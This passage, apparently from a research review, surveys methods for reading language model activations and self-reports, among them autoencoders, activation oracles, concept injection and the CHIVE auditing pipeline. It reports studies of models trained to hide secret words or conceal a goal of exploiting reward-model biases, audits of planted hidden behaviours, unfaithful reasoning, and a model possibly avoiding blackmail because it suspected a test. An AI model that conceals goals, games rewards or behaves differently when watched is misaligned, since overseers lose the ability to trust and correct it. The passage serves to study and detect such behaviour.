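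Denamganaï (2026) proves a more general version of this point in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "king" and "poet" everywhere, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstruction score would be the same, but people would misread every description that used either word. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that readers will understand the descriptions correctly.

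The autoencoders don't seem to rely mainly on a private code, since reconstruction got only slightly worse when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. But descriptions in ordinary English can still be wrong. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner started one autoencoder's training with implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as a standard autoencoder's 0.70, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

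### Useful descriptions with invented details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions separately. They tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, using a language model as the judge. Given only a description, the judge picked the true continuation of the source text from ten options 96.6% to 99.0% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When it checked each claim in the descriptions against the source text, it rated 76.3% to 92.6% of the claims as unsupported or contradicted.

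One source text stated that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but misquoted the name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. A reader could use the description to predict what kind of sentence comes next, but would get the man's name wrong.

Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models and tracked them during training. An index that combined unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for Claude, so the increase may depend on the model or on how it is measured. Neither group found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate.

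The reward helps explain why, because any words that help rebuild the activation raise it, and a false detail can help if it is close to the truth. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true ones hurt reconstruction most on average, but removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. Naming the wrong king from the right dynasty might therefore score higher than naming only the dynasty. In the Hart example, the resemblance of "Gellell" and "Ellzell" to "Grizzell" may have helped the reconstructor.

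### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues identified another weakness in the reward, which is that it gives no credit for some kinds of partial information. When a description fits several activations, the reconstructor does best by aiming for their average. If all activations have length 1 and $\mu$ is the average of those that fit, the smallest possible expected loss is

$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four is zero, so without a description the loss is 2. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" removes half the possibilities, but the average of the remaining two is also zero, so the loss stays at 2 and the verbalizer gets no reward for the true information.

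Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description:

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set how much of the original and how much noise the copy contains. The reconstructor has to separate the original from the noise. If the noisy copy points between north and east, "east or west" now helps, because it rules out north. The reward adds up how well the reconstructor does across many noise levels, so partial information can raise it even when it would not raise the original reward.

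| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary training | The same, Flow-NLA | Correct continuation, ordinary training | The same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Flow-NLA made the descriptions more accurate while barely reducing their usefulness on this test. One possible reason is that vaguer true statements also earn a reward, so guessing a specific detail gives the verbalizer less of an advantage. But the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either, and more than 60% of claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues caution that the reward may not explain the whole improvement, because their set-up also differed in other ways.

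### Support in the text and truth about the computation

These percentages don't measure how often claims about the model's hidden computation are wrong, because Lek and colleagues' judge excluded such claims, along with predictions of what the text would say next. A description might correctly report that a model is planning to write "rabbit" before the word has appeared. It might also accurately report a hint in the prompt that had no effect on the answer. Checking a description against the source text can't show whether the model was planning the word or whether the hint affected the answer.

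Denamganaï tested descriptions on both kinds of truth. In the first test, a judge had to tell a true account of a conversation from as many as eight false ones that differed in one or two details. Some false accounts were easy to spot without any evidence, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from a different conversation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the right description achieved:

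$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with the right description} - \text{score with the wrong one}}{1 - \text{score with the wrong one}}$$

If the judge scores 0.60 with the wrong description and 0.70 with the right one, the gain is 25%. A language model that read the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. It gained 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from than for telling a true account of that conversation from a nearly true one.

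The second test asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could detect the hint's effect from the activation, but the autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its effect. An activation oracle's output didn't help much either. That result is weaker because the oracle had been asked only to describe the text, not to say whether the model had used a hint, and it was reading a layer it hadn't been trained on.

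The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples of this exact question. It may have detected something that correlates with following a hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes might have. Still, for a reader looking for the hint, a verbalizer that omits it is no more useful than a chain of thought that does the same.

### Knowledge that the verbalizer brings

A correct statement about an activation may not come from the activation. If an activation shows only that a text is about Paris, a verbalizer could add from its own knowledge that Paris is in France. It might also reconstruct the source text and reason about that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that, on some tasks, activation descriptions seem to contain nothing the verbalizer couldn't get directly from the model's input.

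Facts that exist only in a model's weights make a better test. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model only a person's name. The oracles, which had never seen these facts, answered about 14% of questions correctly on open models, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. These scores are low, but they suggest that some of the information came from the activations.

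Autoencoders can also find such secrets. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions of activations from twelve models trained to conceal a word contained that word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues instead described the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models. These results are good evidence that the words were in the activations, but they don't show how the models used those words.

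### Confidence and blind spots

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) looks for a way to tell which answers to trust. It tests four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle.

Asking an oracle for its confidence did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. On Gemma-2-9B, the oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In two samples from a model hiding the word "blue", another oracle gave one right answer and one wrong one, both with a stated confidence of 100%. Asking the same question twenty times worked better. The most common answer came up in 75% of attempts on the sample the oracle had answered correctly and in 10% on the other.

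The best method was to list all 20 words and compare the probabilities the oracle gave each. This raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. It also separated right answers from wrong ones best, with an AUC of 92–96%. Most of the oracles' wrong free-text answers had been words such as "secret" or "password", which weren't on the list. The oracles had therefore extracted more information than their written answers showed. But the method requires a list that includes the right answer, and an auditor looking for an unknown motive may not have one. The method also always chooses something from the list, even if every option is wrong.

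Even a confident oracle can have a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, expected that training an oracle on a secret-keeping model's activations would make it better at finding that model's secret. It often made the oracle worse. The effect was strongest with models that had been trained entirely on giving hints:

| Model whose activations the oracle learned from | How often it named the secret word |
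|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations, so the oracle often had the information but didn't include it in its answer. Removing the effect of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers made the right word more likely again. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but "moon" a much higher one. The oracle may have learned to ignore a signal that was present throughout its training and rarely helped it answer the questions. Every oracle did worse on models that had also learned to refuse requests for the secret, and the differences were smaller. These experiments used one base model and five words, so it isn't clear how common such failures are.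 But an oracle's failure to mention something is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Checking a description

The easiest check is to repeat the reading, both at the same token and at nearby ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the text were more likely to be true if they recurred across the last ten tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than specific details. But repetition can't expose a systematic error, because an oracle may miss the same word every time.

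Swapping the activation tests whether the oracle's answer depends on it. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" in 80% of cases when asked whether a model suspected a test. If it still answers "yes" 75% of the time with activations from unrelated runs, most of those answers came from the question or from the oracle's existing biases. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check, keeping a list of candidate concepts fixed while swapping the activation to see whether their ranking changes. Giving a model the source text without the activation is also useful, because it shows how much the model can infer from the text alone.

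When an auditor can list the possible explanations, scoring each one is better than relying on an open-ended answer. The list should include plausible wrong explanations, because Denamganaï's results show that a description can easily identify the right subject without distinguishing between similar accounts of it. Rewording the question also helps, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording could move their oracles' scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. An autoencoder receives no question, so if a suspicion appears in its output, the auditor's question can't have put it there.

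None of these checks establishes what an activation did, so the last step is to confirm the description by another method. When early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian, descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers searched the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. For the sum with the rigged tool, they used an attribution graph.

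Šekrst and Geld object that this kind of confirmation is hardest to get where verbalizers would be most valuable, as with hidden goals or unspoken suspicions. They are right that nobody can look up what a model believes, but researchers can still test a claim about causes. If Claude refrained from blackmail because it suspected a test, reducing that suspicion should make blackmail more likely, while unrelated changes of similar size should not. Such an experiment would have the usual problems of steering, but unlike the reconstruction score, it could show that the description was wrong.

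## Asking the model how it reached its answer

Asking a model how it reached its answer is simpler than training a verbalizer to describe its activations, and most models will reply at length. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think it was imitating how human writers describe their work.

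### Accurate and grounded reports

That report was obviously false, but even a true report may not depend on the state it describes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer. This is true, but the model may be repeating a sentence it learned in training, without consulting any internal state. A network with a different architecture would write the same sentence if its training data contained it. A self-report is *grounded* if it would change if the state it describes changed.

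Lindsey sets four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness:

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | A model responds that it knows a fact it doesn't know |
| Grounding | The description depends causally on the state | A model calls itself a transformer because it learned to |
| Internality | The influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written | A model infers from its own strange replies that someone has bypassed its safety training |
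| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state, and the report draws on this | Researchers stimulate "love", and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love" |

Researchers disagree about what a model's self-report must do to count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan require only that the report be accurate and causally linked to the internal state it describes. They tested this with *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At a low temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that the setting was low, because its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, but it would fail Lindsey's internality criterion because the model inferred the temperature from its own text.

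Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that introspection should also be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation. This advantage is called *privileged access*. In their experiments, models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), one reason is that a model usually reports a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence on request, whatever the real setting.

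### Concept injection

To test for grounding, researchers need to know what state a model is in, and the easiest way to know is to put it there. Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, applies steering to self-reports:

1. Choose a word $c$, such as "bread". Record the activation $h(c)$ just before the model responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for other words:

$$v_c = h(c) - \text{average of } h(c') \text{ over other words } c'$$

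2. Write a prompt which explains that researchers may inject a thought into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add $\alpha v_c$ to the residual stream at one layer while the model reads the question and responds.
4. Repeat the prompt without the injection, to find out how often the model reports a thought that isn't there.

Lindsey counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "bread" could notice that the word is out of place and infer the injection from that. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

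These are the results at the best layer and strength for each model:

| Claude models | Successes with an injection | False alarms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 | About 20% | None |
| Other public models | Lower | Essentially none |
| Variants trained to avoid refusals | Mixed, though clearly above the false-alarm rate for Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 | Sometimes high |
| Base models, which have had only pretraining | No higher than the false-alarm rate | Fairly high |

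The public models gave no false alarms in 100 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Injecting a concept also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so the vectors weren't simply pushing it towards agreement. But even the best models failed about four times in five. Sometimes the concept influenced the text while the model denied noticing anything. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

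A model's denial may reflect how it has learned to talk about itself more than what it can detect. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma 3 27B. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar improvement from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without altering the network, by giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

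Better prompting doesn't always help. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state into a model. The injections changed the model's behaviour, and probes could still detect the state at the point where the model formed its answer. With training, the model could learn to name the state perfectly. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports of the state than matched controls, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

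### Noticing that something is unusual

A model may detect an injected concept without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often noticed an anomaly but made up its content, guessing common, concrete words such as "apple". Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detects and names injections through largely separate mechanisms. In detection, some features respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that produce a default "no". Naming the concept relies mostly on later layers. A model that responds "yes, it's about apples" may therefore have detected the injection but guessed the concept.

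A "yes" could also mean either that the model detected an injection or only that it detected something unusual in its state, because the two always occur together in Lindsey's design. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated them by adding prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything. When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", they often classified these prompts as injections. When they were given a third option for manipulation through the prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

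Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be sensitive to anything irregular. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grew too large. The rule's reports would depend on the activation, but few people would call that self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues' test doesn't rule out self-monitoring, though. They acknowledge that a system could represent its own state correctly without representing where that state came from.

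### Whether a model reports a change, and where

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a stricter task. Their prompt contained ten labelled words. They injected a concept at one of them, or at none, and asked the model which one had changed. The text was identical each time, so it couldn't reveal the answer. They also scored only the first token of the response, so the model had no earlier output to draw on.

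| Model | Right position, with an injection | "None", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would be right 10% of the time. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts each model located best, so scores for an arbitrary concept would be lower. False alarms were also far more common than with Claude. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of clean prompts.

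Zou and colleagues then patched the outputs of attention heads between clean and injected runs. They found 32 *gate heads* in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a change, and one or two *router heads* in a later layer that affect which position it names. Giving the gate heads values from a clean run made the model answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still had values from an injected run.

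In another experiment, the researchers gave the gate heads values from an injection at one position and the router heads values from an injection at another. The three models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. This is good evidence that the reports are grounded, because changing an internal signal changes the reported position as predicted. It is less clear that the gate heads normally matter most, because the researchers trained the selection of heads to have a large effect on the report, and optimising an intervention this way can exaggerate a component's ordinary role.

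The task may also be easier than it looks. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences with a strong injection and asked versions of OLMo 3 32B to identify which one. They also trained a linear probe to do the same. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance, 11.1%. In the finished base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% when trained on shuffled labels. The architecture by itself spreads traces of the injection to later tokens, so a model can learn to report where the injection was made without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

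### A shared cause of choice and report

Injected concepts are artificial, and people usually want to know why a model made an ordinary decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make decisions on a basis they had chosen. The model chose on behalf of fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden weights for features such as noise and price. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

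In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighed each feature. They compared the reported weights with those they inferred from its choices:

| Stage of training | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Atkinson and colleagues call the right-hand figure faithfulness, but it measures only whether the reports are accurate. The model could choose well long before it could describe its choices, and its descriptions improved without any training on them. The researchers suspect that the preferences had moved to earlier layers, where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. Consistent with this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers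 trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

To find out whether accurate reports were also grounded, they made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. All 64 chose well, and only those built on the late checkpoint reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every component of the newly trained weights contributed to the choice, $a_{\text{choice}}$, and to the report, $a_{\text{report}}$. They then compared the two patterns:

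$$\text{attribution similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{choice}} \cdot a_{\text{report}}}{\|a_{\text{choice}}\| \, \|a_{\text{report}}\|}$$

A score of 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. The researchers checked this overlap by switching on only the weights that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer of these weights than the others to recover the same share of their behaviour. Their choices and reports therefore seem to have a common cause, as they would if the reports were grounded.

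The scores overlap, however, so the method separates the two groups on average but can't classify every model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose report is true but doesn't come from whatever produces its choices. The 32 pairs also aren't fully independent. All the accurate reporters started from one checkpoint and all the others from another, so some of the difference in similarity could come from something else that changed between those checkpoints.

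### Evidence for and against privileged access

If a model can consult its own states, it should know things about itself that an equally informed outsider doesn't. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. Without using a chain of thought, both models had to answer hypothetical questions about the first model, such as what the second character of its output would be, or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth.

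On new sets of questions, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, by 17 percentage points, although GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. But the models did poorly at predicting features of long outputs such as stories, and before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

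Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no such advantage in 21 open models without special training. They first measured which of two sentences a model found more probable:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The researchers then asked each model which of two sentences was better English, and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model. This was a demanding comparison because some of the 21 models differed only in their random starting point. A model's answers did match the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than that similarity would predict. The result was the same when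 the models were asked to choose the better next word, even though they compute next-word probabilities anyway.

The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and used different tasks. But Binder and colleagues also compared models from different families. Llama may have learned facts about its own behaviour more easily because it already behaved that way, and a very similar model might have done just as well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test closer to explaining an answer, in which Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses. Both improved substantially, but each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. Barez and colleagues' review concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks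 under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

Even if a model predicts its own answers better than an outsider can, this wouldn't show that it has information about how it reaches them. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict its output by starting to compute it internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. Only that model can run its own computation, so its predictions would be more accurate than an outsider's. But it could correctly predict that its answer will be an even number without any information about how it arrives at that number.

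### From noticing a concept to explaining an answer

A model that notices an injected concept may still be unable to explain how it reached an ordinary answer. The injected concept is usually strong and out of place, and the model is prompted to look for it. The steps behind an ordinary answer don't stand out in this way. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal estimate of "near 92" was a normal part of the sum, so a mechanism that detects unusual states would have missed it. When asked for its method, Haiku described carrying a 1 and didn't mention the estimate.

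An explanation also has to pick out the states that mattered and describe how they combined. A model that correctly reports the concept "bread" has only named a state, which is about as much information as a probe would give. Atkinson's experiment comes closer to an explanation, since the reported weights do govern the model's choices. But the model gave its reports in a separate conversation, so they describe a lasting preference rather than the steps of a particular run.

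Lindsey's experiment with planted words is closer still, because it concerns a response already in the conversation. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it didn't belong, then asked whether the model had meant it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intentional. This report depended on the model's earlier activations, as a grounded report should, but it was false because Lindsey had written the word. A model that checks whether a word fits its earlier activations can therefore be wrong about where the word came from.

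Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as how happy or interested they were from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with readings from probes for the same states. The ratings were only weakly related to readings taken before the question, but more strongly related to readings taken just after it. The question shifted the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last response. Steering along a probe's direction usually moved the rating as expected, so the ratings had some grounding in the model's internal state. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, so a rating of happiness may partly reflect something else.

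To test an explanation directly, researchers could change one step of the computation, keep the visible text and the answer the same, and ask the model how it reached the answer. With 36 + 59, they could weaken the route that estimates the size of the sum, keep only the runs that still gave 95, and compare the explanations with those from ordinary runs. If the answer also changed, the model could infer from a strange total that something had gone wrong. If Haiku still described carrying a 1 every time, its explanation wouldn't depend on that route. If the explanation changed to match the altered step, and unrelated changes of similar size had no such effect, that would be evidence that the explanation was grounded in how the model reached its answer.

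## Testing the tools where the cause is known, and combining their results

Researchers can weaken one of the pathways a model uses for addition, then ask the model how it did a sum. Because they know what they changed, they can check its explanation. For an ordinary answer, nobody has a full list of causes, so if a probe classifies the answer as rationalised and a text monitor does not, researchers have nothing to check either result against.

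Researchers have three ways to make up for not knowing the true cause of a model's answer. They can rerun the model on a changed prompt, train a model so that its answers have a cause they chose, or test whether a tool helps someone predict the model's behaviour on new inputs.

### Labels from changed prompts

Mirtaheri and Belkin got the labels for their probes by rerunning prompts without the hint. They had the models always pick the most probable token so that random sampling couldn't change an answer, though an irrelevant difference in wording still could.

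A label of this kind covers only the influence that the researcher thought to remove. It can also be wrong about how the model reached its answer in a particular run. A model that answers B with and without a hint may still have copied B from the hint when it was there. Mirtaheri and Belkin's scheme labels this answer "aligned", so a probe that correctly detected the copying would be scored as wrong.

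### Models with a planted cause

During training, a program called a reward model often scores a language model's answers, and its scores can be biased. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on documents about a fictional study of such biases, then trained it to exploit some of them, such as by putting chocolate in recipes. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its goal of exploiting them when asked. The model also picked up habits that the documents described but nobody had directly trained, such as ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the poem itself.

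The researchers who traced Haiku's circuits found features in this model that represented its biases. One was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of 100 when they removed the conversation format and kept the same questions. Suppressing the bias features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. When a user asked about law schools, the model ended 42% of its answers with advice to call the emergency services about crimes and 56% with a reminder to vote. Suppressing the features cut these figures to 6% and 0%.

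The chocolate habit worked differently. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but the bias features contributed only weakly in the attribution graph. Most of the influence came from features that are active in recipes generally, so training had probably built a direct habit as well as a goal. Yet suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who relied on that intervention alone might have attributed the answer mainly to the hidden goal, when the goal seems to have made only a small contribution that was enough to change the answer. Researchers who plant a cause know what the model has learned, but they still have to find out which mechanism produced a given answer.

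Planted causes may also be unusually easy to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and gave an AI investigator ten guesses to identify each model's behaviour. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from example conversations. On document-trained models with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the comparable conversation-trained models, the success rate stayed at about 34%. The best tool overall had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, without using activations, and raised success from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%.

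*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of training the same behaviour into a model. The researchers gave 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The tools still found quirks much more easily in some models than in others. Mixing examples of the quirk into data from a model's original training often made it harder to find, and models that had learned it by imitating another model's responses were usually much harder to interpret. A tool that finds a quirk in one model may therefore miss the same quirk in another that behaves almost identically.

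### Whether a tool improves predictions

To test tools on causes that nobody planted, *Would this change your answer?* introduces a pipeline called CHIVE (Karvonen and others, 2026). It works in four steps:

1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator model reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the rate of the behaviour.
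4. A judge model scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. When `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 responses described a range that stopped at about `max`. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the original names had caused it.

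Karvonen's team uses only the measured effects as the answer key, not the written explanations, because a language model wrote those and many are probably incomplete. A predictor model reads the original conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the change was at most 15. Some predictors can also take up to five readings of the target's activations.

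The table gives the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Also an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Also a natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Also a sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions much worse. The readings still changed the predictions. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted no effect more often, so its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

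The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but a reader could already see these in the conversation. In a sample of 479 true claims, only 3 came with a description stating that one caused the other. Descriptions can help a reader predict what text comes next, as Lek and colleagues found, without helping the reader identify what caused the behaviour.

The descriptions can also mislead. When a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting ended the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions were about famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predictor lowered its probability that the setting mattered from 0.56 to 0.32.

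The same kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted secrets. Karvonen's team suggests that a planted secret often appears in the activations as something absent from the prompt, such as a hidden word, whereas the natural causes the team studied are features of the prompt itself.

Tools might still help by suggesting causes that nobody had considered. To check this, the team took four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped explain, including the replies in Russian and the sum with the rigged tool. The team gave two older Claude models only descriptions of the behaviours and asked for possible causes. The reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

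CHIVE doesn't cover every kind of tool. Predictors aren't allowed to steer or patch, because that would come close to running the experiment they are meant to predict, and none of them used circuit tracing. Most of the behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes, and activations might reveal more about sophisticated ones. Even so, Anthropic's post about *Would this change your answer?* concludes that causal claims based on these tools' output are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally check them by intervening. It also points out that most of the case studies in Anthropic's own safety reports don't show what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

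The pipeline also finds unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, it always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. In its chain of thought, it described the show as a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected from random picks. The choice therefore depended much more on the show's position than on its fame.

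Training a model to answer questions about itself may work better than reading its activations. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. In this role, the model uses the same weights to answer questions about its ordinary responses. On tests such as whether the model had changed an ethical judgement to please the user, the observer had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for an outside model that read the transcripts and 0.796 for an activation oracle.

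Two other models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. The observer may have done better because it has access to its own internal state, but the training may also have suited the other two badly, since they scored below the outside model, which had no such training. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, level with that of an outside monitor that also reasoned. The tests required only yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show whether the observer could explain what caused a response.

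### Base rates

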